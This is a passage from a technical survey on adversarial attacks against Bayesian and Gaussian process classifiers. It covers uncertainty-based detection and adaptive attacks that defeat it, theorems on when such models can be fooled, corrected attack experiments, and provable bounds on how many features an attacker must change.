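For the two iterative attacks, the entropy figures are far below 0.5, so the network was nearly always more certain about the altered images than about the harmless ones. A defender could reverse the test and reject images with unusually low entropy, but an attacker who knew this could stop altering the image once the network's confidence reached a more typical level. Mutual information tends to be higher for the altered images, as a defender would want, but at 0.73 it is a weak detector even against attackers who don't try to evade it.

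Recent results show the same difference between uncertainty measures. *Calibrating Uncertainty for Zero-Shot Adversarial CLIP* (2025) reports that three standard attacks on CLIP, a model that matches images with text, lowered accuracy and entropy on most of 16 datasets. *Attribution Graphs and Causal Probing for Mechanistic Discovery and Bias Repair* (2025) reports that dropout uncertainty in a classifier of celebrity faces rose sharply under standard gradient attacks, and calls it a reliable signal for flagging unusual inputs. Grosse and colleagues had also tested their 2017 GP detector only against attacks that ignored it, and an adaptive attack later defeated it.

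According to Ledda and colleagues, an early detector based on dropout variance caught 96% of adversarial examples on CIFAR-10 with 1% false alarms, but Carlini and Wagner then designed an adaptive attack that got past it 98% of the time. The attack pushes the average prediction towards the most likely wrong class and keeps going after the label has changed. The variance rises while the dropout runs disagree and falls once they agree on the wrong answer, just as it does on the way from 0.5 to −0.5 in the two-point example. Because the attack continues past the label change, it needed notably large changes to the images.

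### Attacks on the uncertainty estimate alone

Some attackers may care only about the model's uncertainty, not the label. If a hospital sends only uncertain scans to a doctor, an attacker could hide a doubtful case by lowering its uncertainty, or overload the doctors by raising the uncertainty of every scan. Ledda and colleagues (2023) call these overconfidence and underconfidence attacks. They implemented the overconfidence attack against neural networks, in one variant by pushing the prediction further towards the class the model already favours. This lowered the uncertainty more effectively than attacks that also had to change the label, which makes sense because the input never has to cross the decision boundary, where the model is least certain.

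Arce, Naveiro and Ríos Insua (2025), in *Evasion Attacks Against Bayesian Predictive Models*, generalise the idea. Their attacker chooses a target distribution for the prediction and searches for the permitted input whose predictive distribution is closest to it in Kullback-Leibler divergence. The gradient contains a ratio of two posterior averages. Estimating each average separately from samples gives a biased result, so they use a correction that removes the bias. The method needs only samples from the predictive distribution, which can also be drawn from a GP classifier. Their experiments cover Bayesian linear regression and BNNs. Bayesian linear regression is a GP with a linear kernel, but it is not a classifier, and its variance does not level off far from the data as it does with an RBF kernel.

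Adversarial training, the most widely used defence against ordinary adversarial examples, trains a network on attacked inputs. *Robustness Meets Uncertainty* (2026) tested how well the uncertainty of such networks separates right from wrong predictions. For a standard adversarially trained network on CIFAR-10, the probability that a wrong answer was more uncertain than a right one fell from 87% on clean images to 78% under a 100-step PGD attack, while accuracy fell from 85% to 54%. The uncertainty thus kept much of its usefulness under PGD, but PGD is not designed to corrupt it.

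Ledda, Scodeller and colleagues, in *On the robustness of adversarial training against uncertainty attacks* (2026), attacked the uncertainty itself. They took 23 adversarially trained networks, 15 for CIFAR-10 and 8 for the larger ImageNet, and used PGD to push the entropy of each prediction as low and as high as possible within the usual perturbation limits. They call the gap between the two the uncertainty span. On CIFAR-10 the networks' average spans ranged from 0.34 to 0.92, or 15% to 40% of the maximum possible entropy. One network had a span of only 0.15, but they mark this result as unreliable because the network's gradients are known to mislead attacks. On ImageNet the spans ranged from 20% to 33% of the maximum.

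Their explanation is that adversarial training makes a network more cautious. In an idealised two-class model with unlimited data, if the attacker can shift predictions by 0.2, the trained network predicts 0.74 for a class whose true probability is 0.9. An overconfidence attack then starts from a higher entropy and has to reduce it by more. But the network also understates its confidence on clean inputs, as most of the 23 models did.

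A network can still have more robust labels than another but less robust uncertainty. The network with the widest span on CIFAR-10 resisted 64% of ordinary attacks, while another with a narrower span resisted 49%. Ledda and colleagues also mixed in images from classes that the networks had never seen and attacked those images to lower the entropy of the predictions. For the network with the widest span, the AUC for recognising unfamiliar images fell from 0.84 to 0.35, which means that it was usually more certain about the unfamiliar images than the familiar ones after the attack.

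All these measurements use the entropy of a single network's output. Ledda and colleagues point out that adversarially trained Bayesian models are hard to find, so there is little evidence on whether adversarial training would also protect a variance like the one a GP computes.

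## Mathematical arguments about when Bayesian classifiers can be fooled

HCLU attacks fooled the GP classifiers that Grosse and colleagues trained, but they might have failed against a classifier with a different kernel or a better approximation. Some researchers have therefore looked for general proofs. *Sufficient Conditions for Idealised Models to Have No Adversarial Examples* (Gal and Smith, 2018) describes an ideal model that no attacker can fool. A theorem about GPs from the same year seems to imply the opposite, that a model becomes vulnerable as soon as it learns anything.

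### An ideal model without adversarial examples

Gal and Smith count only confident predictions. They choose a small threshold ε, for example 0.1, and call a two-class prediction confident if the probability of class 1 is above 1 − ε or below ε. An adversarial example is then one of two things:

- an input far from the training data that the model classifies with confidence, such as an image of noise
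- an input x + η, where η is a small change and the model is confident at both x and x + η but chooses different classes

A label that flips with a probability of 0.55 does not count.

The theorem has two conditions. The invariance condition requires the model to give the correct class a probability of exactly 1 at every training point and at every transformed copy that keeps the point's true class. For example, if shifting a digit by two pixels never changes which digit it is, the model must classify the shifted copies with the same certainty as the original. The copies don't need to appear in the training data, because the designer can build the invariance into the model.

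For all inputs outside certain balls around these points, the uncertainty condition requires the mutual information between the model's parameters and the label to exceed H(ε), the entropy of a prediction with probability ε. For ε = 0.1, H(ε) is 0.325 nats.

The proof then takes three steps:

1. The model's output is continuous and equals exactly 0 or 1 at each training point. Each training point therefore has a ball around it in which the prediction stays confident and the class stays the same.
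2. Outside all the balls, the mutual information exceeds H(ε). The entropy of the prediction is at least as large as the mutual information, so the probability must lie between ε and 1 − ε. The model is not confident there, and the definition excludes such inputs.
3. Every input is either inside a ball or outside all of them, so none is adversarial.

The conditions already contain much of the conclusion, because the uncertainty condition rules out confident predictions away from the training points. The proof also doesn't rule out every attack. The radius of a ball depends on how slowly the model's output changes, not on where the true class changes, so the model could be confidently wrong near the edge. Two balls with opposite labels could also lie close together, so that a short step from one to the other would flip a confident prediction. The theorem excludes this only if a "small" perturbation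 is one that stays inside a single ball.

Without the invariance condition, a model could satisfy the theorem by reporting high uncertainty everywhere except at its training points. Gal and Smith illustrate the role of invariance with two concentric spheres in a high-dimensional space, with radii 1 and 1.3, each forming one class. Earlier researchers had trained an ordinary network on 50 million points from these spheres and still found adversarial examples on the spheres. A rotation-invariant model needs only one training point per sphere to classify both correctly. Nobody has a complete list of the transformations that preserve the class of a photograph, and Gal and Smith concede that drawing one up is very difficult.

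They also do not claim that an ideal model exists. To see how close a real one comes, they trained a BNN with Hamiltonian Monte Carlo (HMC), a slow sampling method that approximates the exact posterior better than faster methods do. The images were artificial digits from a generator with a known probability density. The network was more uncertain about low-density images, as the theory requires. With changes of up to 0.1 per pixel, a momentum-based iterative attack altered 14% of the BNN's labels, and random noise altered 10%. On an ordinary network, the attack altered 52% and noise altered 3%. At a limit of 0.2, the attack altered 32% of the BNN's labels and 97% of the ordinary network's. However, the attack drew a new network from the posterior for each gradient, and an attack on the average prediction of many networks might have altered more labels.

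### Which conditions an RBF Gaussian process meets

Far from its training data, a GP with an RBF kernel predicts a probability that approaches 0.5, so it never classifies distant noise with confidence. Gal and Smith give it as an example of a model whose uncertainty increases away from the data, but warn that other GPs may not behave this way. With a linear kernel, for example, the latent mean and standard deviation both grow in proportion to distance, so confidence levels off instead of returning to 0.5.

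Even the RBF kernel can fail the uncertainty condition as written. With a prior variance of 1 and the probit link, the class probability of a function drawn from the prior is uniform between 0 and 1. Its average entropy is 0.5 nats, and the entropy of the averaged prediction is 0.693. The mutual information is the difference, 0.193, which is below the required 0.325 even infinitely far from the data. A prior variance of 4 raises it to about 0.37, which is enough. The conditions are sufficient for safety but not necessary, and the failure at variance 1 does no harm far from the data because the prediction there is 0.5.

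The model cannot be certain at the training points, because the probit formula gives exactly 0 or 1 only when the latent mean is infinite. Requiring only that the model be confident at every training point would still guarantee a ball around each one. The two-point example fails even this weaker requirement, because its confidence never exceeds about 0.85. It has no adversarial examples at ε = 0.1, but only because it is never confident.

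Invariance is the largest obstacle. An RBF kernel on raw pixels measures the distance between images, and a digit shifted by a few pixels can be far from the original. A designer can build some invariances into a kernel, but only known ones. HCLU examples show that trained GPs do not come close to the ideal model, which would have either classified those inputs correctly or been unsure about them.

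### Does learning itself make a GP vulnerable?

*Killing Four Birds with one Gaussian Process* (Grosse, Smith and Backes, 2018) starts from a classifier that is secure by construction. The classifier places a ball around each training point, small enough that the true class is the same everywhere inside it. It gives any input inside a ball the label of that training point and rejects all other inputs. To change the label, an attacker has to move the input into a ball of another class, where the new label is correct.

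A GP with a prior variance of 1 can imitate this classifier. The ball around a training point contains all inputs whose kernel value with that point is at least ρ, and the GP rejects an input if its latent mean lies between −ρ and ρ. No input may have a positive kernel value with two training points. The kernel value between any two training points is then zero, so the kernel matrix K is the identity matrix and the latent mean near training point i is yᵢ k(x, xᵢ). An RBF kernel never reaches zero, so it can only approximate this. The conference version (Grosse, Smith and Backes, 2021) assumes a kernel that becomes exactly zero at a finite distance.

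Their theorem is that either K resembles the identity matrix or the GP learns, and that a GP that learns may classify inputs outside all the balls. For the proof, they take the point outside the balls with the highest latent mean. If the mean there exceeds the threshold ρ, the GP assigns a class outside the balls. If it does not, the mean doesn't exceed ρ anywhere else outside the balls either, and the GP has no advantage over the secure classifier. The same reasoning with the lowest mean covers the other class.

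A short length-scale brings the two-point example close to the secure case. At a length-scale of 0.3, the kernel value between the training inputs drops from 0.135 to about 2 × 10⁻¹⁰, so K is almost the identity matrix. At x = 0.5, the latent mean falls from 0.645 to 0.249, the variance rises from 0.178 to 0.938, and the probability of class +1 falls from 0.72 to 0.57. With ρ = 0.5, the GP would reject this input even though nobody has tampered with it. It would accept only inputs within about 0.35 of a training point.

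The guarantee does not cover inputs classified outside the balls, but such inputs are not necessarily adversarial. Suppose that both training inputs, −1 and +1, have the label +1, with a length-scale of 1 and ρ = 0.7. The balls then have a radius of 0.845 and leave a gap around 0. The latent mean at 0 is 1.07, well above the threshold, so the GP puts 0 in class +1. This is a correct generalisation unless the other class occupies the gap, and the theorem does not address whether it does.

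With the original labels, −1 and +1, suppose that the true boundary lies at 0. The GP with length-scale 1 also has its boundary at 0, so an attacker cannot find an input that it mislabels. Yet this GP has learned, its kernel matrix is not the identity, and it assigns classes outside the balls. The 2018 version is therefore right to claim only that generalisation "might enable" attacks. The 2021 version concludes that any learned GP is vulnerable, which the theorem does not establish.

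Gal and Smith's spheres also show that a nearly diagonal kernel matrix can go with excellent generalisation. Take a kernel that compares only the distances of two inputs from the centre:

k(x, x′) = exp(−(|x| − |x′|)² / 2ℓ²)

With ℓ = 0.05 and one training point on each sphere, the kernel value between the two points is about 10⁻⁸. The GP still classifies every point on both spheres correctly, because each "ball" is now a whole shell. An attacker has to move an input by about 0.15, half the gap between the spheres, to change its class. The GP generalises because its designer knew that rotation is irrelevant, not because the training points interact. Grosse and colleagues' argument applies to plain distance-based kernels, which do not encode such knowledge, and it is correct that tighter balls mean more rejected inputs for those kernels.

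### Short and long length-scales under attack

The conference version also reports experiments on this trade-off. For each of eight tasks, Grosse and colleagues trained two GPs, one with a short length-scale and one with a long one, and chose the length-scales so that both GPs had similar accuracy on clean data. The tasks used datasets including Hidost and Drebin, which are collections of malware, and SVHN, which contains photographs of house numbers.

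| Task | Training inputs | Short length-scale | Accuracy | Long length-scale | Accuracy |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Hidost (PDF files) | 500 | 0.5 | 98.4% | 1.9 | 99.6% |
| Drebin (Android apps) | 750 | 0.5 | 94.0% | 1.9 | 94.8% |
| Spam | 500 | 0.3 | 91.7% | 5 | 90.2% |
| Fake banknotes | 500 | 0.3 | 100% | 2 | 100% |
| MNIST, 9 against 1 | 500 | 1 | 98.3% | 8 | 99.5% |
| MNIST, 3 against 8 | 500 | 1 | 93.4% | 8 | 97.1% |
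| SVHN, 9 against 1 | 1,500 | 8 | 88.5% | 16 | 87.6% |
| SVHN, 1 against 0 | 1,500 | 8 | 88.7% | 16 | 88.7% |

They attacked these GPs with examples transferred from neural networks, a linear support vector machine and a substitute GP, rather than computing attacks on the GPs directly. This avoids the problem of tiny gradients at short length-scales. They generated the examples with the fast gradient sign method, the Jacobian saliency method and the Carlini-Wagner attacks.

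The researchers expected long length-scales to do better, because the output then changes more slowly. In fact, short length-scales kept more of the altered inputs in their original class when a one-step attack changed every feature by more than 0.01. Long length-scales did better against optimised attacks such as the L2 version of Carlini-Wagner. (The text and the figure caption disagree about the meaning of a positive value in the plot, but the written conclusions agree with each other.)

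A short calculation helps explain the result for one-step attacks. Changing each of 784 pixels by 0.3 moves an MNIST image by 8.4 in the L2 norm. If the original image had been in the training set, its kernel value with the altered copy would be about 0.58 at a length-scale of 8, but only about 5 × 10⁻¹⁶ at a length-scale of 1. The GP with the long length-scale may therefore classify the altered image confidently because it still counts as similar to the training data, while the GP with the short length-scale has almost no training evidence about the image and can reject it.

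An optimised attack makes a much smaller change to the input, so the shape of the decision boundary matters more. Grosse and colleagues plotted GPs trained on two interlocking crescents and found a very uneven boundary when the length-scale was short. They suggest that a careful attack can exploit the places where such a boundary comes close to an input.

Rejecting inputs with a latent mean of zero made no difference at long length-scales. At short length-scales, it helped or had no effect, except in two cases on Hidost, where the default class happened to be right. On clean Drebin data, rejection cut the accuracy of the GP with the short length-scale from 94% to 54.4%. Much of its apparent accuracy had come from the default class, so "similar accuracy" does not mean the two GPs had learned equally well.

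The experiments show that a ranking of the GPs based on one kind of attack may not hold for another. They used only two length-scales per task and no attack tailored to either, so they are not enough to rank the GPs by overall robustness. The study also found that short length-scales made it easier to tell which examples were in the training data, while long ones made the length-scale itself easier to estimate.

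### Gradients that cancel out

Most attacks follow a gradient, which Carbone, Laurenti and colleagues (2020) claimed vanishes in a BNN with very wide layers and a very large training set, in *Robustness of Bayesian Neural Networks to Gradient-Based Attacks*. Bortolussi, Carbone and colleagues (2022) then gave a proof using GPs in *On the Robustness of Bayesian Neural Networks to Adversarial Attacks*. The proof works because a BNN becomes a GP as its layers become infinitely wide.

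Real images fill only a small part of the space of all pixel patterns. Suppose that they lie on a surface in that space and that a model has zero loss everywhere on it. The loss then stays constant along the surface, so any remaining gradient must point away from it. The training data do not determine how the model behaves in that direction. For every very wide network that fits the data and slopes upwards in that direction, another fits equally well and slopes downwards by the same amount. An ordinary network has one of these slopes, whereas a Bayesian neural network averages over many, and they may cancel.

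In the final version, Bortolussi, Carbone and colleagues (2025) prove the cancellation for GPs when the surface is flat, that is, a linear subspace. With the RBF kernel, the gradient of the latent mean is a weighted sum of the differences xᵢ − x. If x and all the training inputs lie in the subspace, so does every difference, and the gradient has no component at right angles to the subspace. This holds for any number of training points and for both the Laplace approximation and EP, which change only the weights tᵢ.

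With the RBF kernel, moving x at right angles to the subspace never changes the predicted class, however far it moves. A move of distance h adds h² to the squared distance from x to every training input, which multiplies every kernel value, and therefore the latent mean, by exp(−h²/2ℓ²). The mean shrinks but cannot change sign. Suppose the two training inputs are (−1, 0) and (1, 0) and the test input is (0.5, 0). Moving the test input to (0.5, 1) lowers the probability of class +1 from 0.72 to 0.62, so the label stays the same. In MNIST, some border pixels are black in every training image, so brightening only those pixels cannot change an RBF-kernel GP's label for an ordinary digit.

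An attacker can still succeed by moving along the subspace. In the same example, the gradient at (0.5, 0) is (1.07, 0), and an attacker who moves left along this direction flips the label, just as in one dimension. To rule this out, Bortolussi and colleagues need zero loss on the whole surface. A smooth class probability cannot have zero loss where two classes meet, because it would have to jump from 0 to 1 there.

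They acknowledge further limits. The cancellation holds only on average, and individual functions drawn from the posterior keep their slopes. The proof assumes a flat surface, although they expect it to hold approximately on a curved one if the kernel responds mainly to nearby training points. The proof also requires the true posterior, which is rarely available for a neural network. An attack that does not use gradients might still succeed.

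Their experiments seemed to support the theory. On artificial data along a line, the average gradient at right angles to the line was zero for a GP and close to zero for a BNN. They also trained more than 1,000 networks on MNIST and Fashion-MNIST. Among the networks trained with HMC, the more accurate ones tended to be more robust to the fast gradient sign method, whereas among ordinary networks the more accurate ones tended to be less robust. An attack called ZOO, which estimates the gradient from the model's outputs, was also less effective on the BNNs.

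### Errors in the attacks

Feng, Rudner and colleagues (2024), in *Attacking Bayes*, examined the code behind the 2020 and 2022 papers and found three faults in the attacks.

- The attacks averaged the gradients of the individual networks' losses, when they should have used the loss of the average prediction. Suppose that one network gives the true class a probability of 0.99 and another gives it 0.01. Pushing the second down to 0.001 raises the average loss by 1.15 but lowers the average probability by only 0.0045. An attack on the average loss therefore wastes effort on networks that it has already fooled.
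- Some scores were so large that the computer rounded the gradients to zero, and the attack then had no direction to follow.
- The code applied the softmax function, which converts scores into probabilities, twice. With ten classes, the second application turns a probability of 1 into about 0.23, which distorts the loss that the attack tries to raise.

The table gives accuracy on attacked MNIST images before and after Feng and colleagues corrected these faults. Variational inference is a faster but less exact alternative to HMC.

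| Training method | Attack | Originally reported | After correction |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| HMC | Fast gradient sign | 96.0% | 11.6% |
| HMC | PGD, 40 steps | 97.0% | 2.2% |
| Variational inference | Fast gradient sign | 93.6% | 51.5% |
| Variational inference | PGD, 40 steps | 93.8% | 0.07% |

Feng and colleagues also trained their own networks. With changes of up to 0.3 per pixel on MNIST, PGD reduced the accuracy of an HMC network from 99.3% to 0.6%, and that of an ordinary network of the same design to 1.1%. They found no significant difference between the two at smaller limits either. The journal accepted the final version of Bortolussi and colleagues' paper in March 2024, just before this critique appeared, so the paper does not include experiments that address the critique.

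Feng and colleagues also found the double softmax in Smith and Gal's test of a dropout detector on cats and dogs, along with incorrectly cropped noisy images and a leak of information between test images. After they fixed these errors, the detector did no better than chance, so even the modest score of 0.73 for mutual information overstated how well it worked.

For a harder test of detection, they designed an attack that uses 40 steps to change the label and another 40 to lower the uncertainty. They mixed clean and attacked images in equal numbers and rejected the most uncertain ones first. If every attack succeeds, a perfect detector scores 87.5 on their scale, random rejection scores 50 and the worst possible detector scores 12.5. On MNIST, the three approximate methods scored between 17.5 and 27.3. HMC scored 60.2, so its uncertainty was still slightly useful there, but it scored only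 41.3 on Fashion-MNIST.

Feng and colleagues dispute the evidence that the theorem protects real networks, but not the theorem itself. They tested no GPs, so their results do not show how vulnerable GPs are. The theorem applies directly to GPs, but it covers only directions at right angles to the data, and the attacks on GPs in earlier experiments could also move along the data. An attacker also has an easier task with a GP than with a BNN, because a formula gives the averaged gradient without sampling. Feng and colleagues recommend watching the gradients throughout an attack and increasing the permitted change until the model fails. Both checks work equally well for a GP, whose gradients can also round to zero.

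## Bounds that hold for every possible input

Michael Smith, Grosse and colleagues (2023), in *Adversarial vulnerability bounds for Gaussian process classification*, compute a robustness guarantee for a particular trained GP classifier, which the theorems about ideal models and flat data do not provide. Their adversarial bound is a lower limit on the number of input features that an attacker must change to turn a confident prediction of one class into a confident prediction of the other. It holds for every input the classifier could receive, including unseen ones. Guarantees of any kind are scarce for GPs, and *Generalization Certificates for Adversarially Robust Bayesian Linear Regression* (2025) describes the area as relatively underexplored.

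### From one confident answer to the opposite one

No guarantee can rule out label changes for every input, because the smallest change can flip an input next to the decision boundary. Smith and colleagues therefore count only attacks that turn one confident prediction into another. In their example, a self-driving car that is only 55% sure a traffic light is green should stop anyway, so the dangerous attack is one that takes the car from 99% sure of red to 99% sure of green.

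They compute the latent mean at every training input and call a prediction confident if its latent mean lies below the 5th percentile of these values or above the 95th. They do not use a fixed probability such as 95%, because a designer could then make any model look safe by shrinking its outputs until they never reached that threshold. The attacker has to move the latent mean by at least the distance between the two percentiles, written Δ below.

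This definition corrects for shrinkage, but the threshold for "confident" can then be very low. In one of their experiments Δ is 0.321. With the logistic curve they use, two latent values 0.321 apart give probabilities that differ by at most 8 percentage points, such as 46% and 54%, and at 54% the car should have stopped.

The attacker may know everything about the model and may set each chosen feature to any value in its permitted range, which the derivation scales to between 0 and 1. The only limit is on the number of features changed, known as an L0 limit. Smith and colleagues consider this the most realistic kind of limit, since a spammer controls only some of the features a filter uses and a sticker covers only part of a road sign.

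### The largest effect of one feature

The derivation starts from the latent mean as a weighted sum of kernel values, μ(x) = Σᵢ tᵢ k(x, xᵢ). The exponent of the RBF kernel is a sum over features, so the kernel is a product with one factor per feature. Suppose that the attacker changes a single feature from u to u′. Let uᵢ be the value of that feature in training input i, let g(u, uᵢ) = exp(−(u − uᵢ)²/2ℓ²) be its factor, and let rᵢ be the product of all the other factors and the prior variance. The latent mean then changes by

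Σᵢ tᵢ rᵢ [g(u′, uᵢ) − g(u, uᵢ)]

Nobody knows in advance where the attacker will start or stop. The bound therefore gives each training input the start and end that would raise its own term the most. For a positive weight, the feature should start at whichever end of the range is farther from uᵢ and stop at uᵢ, and for a negative weight it should do the reverse. Either way, the term is at most bᵢrᵢ, with

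bᵢ = |tᵢ| × [1 − g(farther end, uᵢ)]

The change in the latent mean is therefore at most Σᵢ bᵢrᵢ. This is usually an overestimate, because the sum allows a different pair of start and end values for each training input, while the attacker can choose only one pair. The factors rᵢ still depend on the other features of the unknown input, so the last step is to maximize the sum over all possible values of those features. The maximum, v, bounds how much changing the one feature can shift the latent mean from any starting point.

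Changing one feature moves the latent mean by at most that feature's limit v, whatever changes came before it. Changing several features therefore moves the mean by at most the sum of their limits. The adversarial bound is the smallest number of features whose limits add up to at least Δ, which is found by adding the limits from largest to smallest until the total reaches Δ.

### A case with two features

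An example model has a length-scale of 1, a prior variance of 1, no noise and two training inputs, (0, 0) with target −1 and (1, 1) with target +1. The kernel value between the inputs is exp(−1), or 0.368, which gives weights of −1.582 and +1.582. The latent means at the inputs are −1 and +1, and using these as the thresholds makes Δ equal to 2.

For the first feature, both training inputs have b = 1.582 × (1 − exp(−½)) = 0.622. The sum is largest when the second feature is 0.5, where both factors r are 0.882, so v = 0.622 × (0.882 + 0.882) = 1.10. The second feature has the same limit by symmetry. Changing one feature can move the latent mean by at most 1.10, which is less than the required 2, but changing both could move it by up to 2.20, so the adversarial bound is two features.

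The bound is exact here because changing both features takes (0, 0) to (1, 1) and raises the mean by exactly 2. The total of 2.20 is slightly too high because each limit assumes the other feature is at 0.5.

This protection does not extend to inputs that the model initially classifies without confidence. At (0, 0.9) the latent mean is −0.10, so the model narrowly chooses class −1. Changing only the first feature, from 0 to 1, raises the mean to 0.93, close to its value at the training input (1, 1), and the model makes a nearly confident mistake.

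### Making the maximum computable

Finding v means finding the peak of a sum of RBF bumps, and there is no general formula for that peak. With few features, one can evaluate the sum on a regular grid and correct for a peak that lies between grid points. In d dimensions with spacing h, every point is within h√d/2 of a grid point. Smith and colleagues prove that the ratio of the true peak to the largest grid value is greatest when all the bumps are centred on one point at that distance from the grid. Dividing the largest grid value by exp(−h²d/8ℓ²) therefore gives an upper bound. In the two-feature case, the largest value on a grid consisting only of 0 and 1 is 1.00, and the correction raises this to 1.13, above the true peak of 1.10.

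Grids become impractical as the number of features grows. With 43 pixels, one of them under attack, a grid with only two values for each of the other 42 would have over four trillion points. The algorithm therefore projects the centres of the bumps onto a few principal components, the directions in which they vary most. Projection never increases the distance between two points, so no kernel value falls and the peak of the projected sum is at least as high as the original peak.

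That argument requires positive weights, so the algorithm pairs each negative bump with a nearby positive one and replaces both with a single positive bump. The new bump is centred at the peak of the pair's sum and is never lower than that sum.

Negative weights arise from a refinement that makes the bound tight enough to be useful. If the latent mean has four well-separated bumps of height 1 in a row along one feature, moving along the row can raise it by about 1, from a valley to a summit, but the basic bound adds all four possible increases and gives 4. Smith and colleagues cut the range of the feature into slices and compute a separate bound for each run of neighbouring slices that the attacker's path might cover. A path that starts in the first slice and ends in the last ends far from the first bump, so that bump cannot contribute an increase. With three slices, the bound for such a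 path drops below 1.5. The bound that holds for every path is the largest over all runs, in both directions.

More slices give tighter bounds, but the computing time grows with the square of their number. The algorithm can save time by running with few slices first and then refining only the worst cases. *Adversarial Vulnerability Bounds for Gaussian Process Classification* (Smith, Grosse and colleagues, 2019), the preprint of the same work, gives an example using digits reduced to 3 by 3 pixels. The first pass limited the effect of one pixel to 0.988, which was too high to guarantee anything because Δ was 0.532. Refinement lowered the limit to 0.509, which proves that the attacker must change at least two pixels.

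### Bounds on real data

Smith and colleagues compared GP classifiers with logistic regression, a linear model for which the same calculation needs only the sorted weights. Each model in the table was trained on 100 examples. The last two columns give the best reported bounds, where a bound of 1 provides no guarantee.

| Task | Features | GP: features to change | Logistic regression: features to change |
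| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| MNIST at 8 × 8 pixels, 3 against 5 | 43 | 3 | 2 |
| Credit approval | 14 | 3 | 1 |
| Banknote forgery | 4 | 2 | 1 |
| Spam | 57 | 1 | 1 |

On the digits, the GP was also more accurate, at over 80% compared with about 70% for the linear model. But the preprint opens with a logistic regression that reached 84.5% on the same kind of task, so the GP's advantage may depend on how strongly the linear model was regularised. On spam, both models were over 85% accurate, but changing a single feature might be enough to make either one confidently wrong. This matters when an attacker can add a word to a message.

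The method also gave a bound for an artificial dataset that no linear model can separate, with three clusters along the diagonal of an eight-dimensional cube. Logistic regression did no better than chance on it, while the GP was 96% accurate and an attacker had to change at least two features. Δ was only 0.321 in this experiment, so the guarantee covers changes between two predictions with very low confidence.

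### How close the bounds come to real attacks

A successful attack gives an upper limit on the number of features needed, and the adversarial bound gives a lower limit. For a GP that separated handwritten 0s from 1s, the lower limit was 3 pixels. Smith and colleagues then attacked all 470 confidently classified test images. The usual Jacobian saliency method often failed because pushing a pixel to its extreme value moved the image away from the training data. They kept the method's rule for choosing a pixel but searched that pixel's range for the value with the greatest effect. The best attack needed 5 pixels, so the true minimum is between 3 and 5.

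On the artificial clusters, the bound on how far changing one feature could move the latent mean was 0.220, and a brute-force search found a change of 0.144. In a three-dimensional example from the preprint, the bound for two features was 3.94, and the largest change in a million random tests was 3.49. Because Δ was 3.97, all three features have to change to move the mean by Δ, although the margin is only 0.03. Random tests can miss the worst case, so the bounds may be tighter than these gaps suggest.

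### Trading accuracy for a larger bound

For the full 28 by 28 pixel images of 0s and 1s, Smith and colleagues used 475 pixels, 1,000 training images and four inducing points, and varied the length-scale.

| Length-scale | Accuracy | Pixels to change | Δ |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2.2 | 90.5% | 15 | 12.5 |
| 10 | 100% | 76 | 4.9 |
| 21.5 | 100% | 44 | 3.5 |
| 46.4 | 99.0% | 58 | 2.5 |

A longer length-scale flattens the latent function, so each pixel has less influence. It also brings the two thresholds closer together, which helps the attacker, so the bound does not rise steadily with the length-scale. Longer length-scales gave larger bounds on most of the datasets, but on the banknotes dataset the shortest length-scale gave a more accurate and more robust classifier than the middle ones.

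The number of inducing points had a stronger effect. The next table comes from the credit data, with 400 training examples, a length-scale of 2 and 100 slices.

| Inducing points | Accuracy | Δ | Limit for one feature | Features to change |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2 | 79% | 2.28 | 1.62 | 2 |
| 4 | 80% | 2.13 | 1.88 | 2 |
| 6 | 82% | 1.94 | 2.64 | 1 |
| 8 | 82% | 1.44 | 23.22 | 1 |
| 10 | 82% | 1.33 | 70.77 | 1 |

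Going from four to six inducing points raised accuracy by two percentage points but lost the guarantee. The jump to 23 and then 71 probably has a numerical cause. When two inducing points are close together, their weights can become very large and opposite in sign. For example, two points with targets −1 and +1 and a kernel value of 0.99 get weights of ±100. These weights nearly cancel in the latent mean, but the bound treats them separately and so keeps much of their size.

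However, the classifiers with more inducing points really were vulnerable. Smith and colleagues tested five million pairs of inputs that differed in up to three features, and found that changing one feature was enough for a successful attack on classifiers with six or more inducing points. With two inducing points, the tests suggested that an attack had to change at least three features, one more than the bound guarantees.

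Fewer inducing points did not always help. In separating the digits 0 to 4 from 5 to 9, the bound reached two pixels only with 128 inducing points, the most tried. Smith and colleagues suspect that the placement of the points matters, and suggest choosing their positions for robustness as well as fit.

### Beyond the RBF kernel

The derivation depends on splitting the kernel into one factor per feature, which most other distance-based kernels do not allow. For these kernels, Smith and colleagues use weighted sums of RBF kernels with different length-scales as approximations. One sum is never below the target kernel and another is never above it, and each term of the calculation uses whichever sum keeps the bound valid. The approximation has to hold only up to the longest distance within the permitted range of inputs.

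Smith and colleagues tried this on the exponential kernel, exp(−|x − x′|/ℓ), by approximating it with seven RBF kernels, which can take up to seven times as long to compute. On small digit images with 35 pixels, the two kernels had similar accuracy, 74% for the RBF kernel and 76.5% for the exponential. For the RBF kernel, the limit for one pixel was 1.88, below the Δ of 2.44, which guarantees that an attacker needs to change at least two pixels. For the exponential kernel, the limit was 5.74, above the Δ of 3.18, so there is no guarantee. Smith and colleagues attribute this mainly to the steeper latent function that the exponential kernel produces, and only partly to the approximation.

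### Attacks outside the bound

Proving that 76 pixels are necessary does not help against an attacker who changes all 475 slightly, as the fast gradient sign method does.

The bound also covers only two classes. With more than two, a rise in one class's latent value may not raise its probability, because the values of other classes may rise further. Smith and colleagues used only the Laplace approximation, but the derivation does not depend on where the weights come from, so it should also apply to expectation propagation.

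### The missing variance

Blaas, Cardelli and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Robustness Guarantees for Classification with Gaussian Processes*, objected that the method uses only the latent mean and ignores the uncertainty that distinguishes a GP from other classifiers. Patanè and colleagues, largely the same group, repeated the objection in 2021. The group's own method uses the full posterior, but its guarantees cover only a chosen region of the input space.

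The objection does not apply when only the label matters, because the latent mean alone determines the class. Leaving out the variance makes the bound conservative but still valid for an attack from one confident class to the other, because variance only raises the latent mean needed to reach a given confidence.

This can also be applied to fixed probabilities, as with the credit data. Raising the probability from 5% to 95% on the logistic curve requires a latent change of 5.89. (The paper gives 2.94, which is the distance from 50% to 95%, but its bounds use percentiles, so this does not affect them.) With four inducing points, the three most influential features together can move the latent mean by at most 5.29, and the top four by at most 6.89. An attacker must therefore change at least four features to go from 5% to 95%, whatever the variance, compared with the two guaranteed by the percentile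 thresholds.

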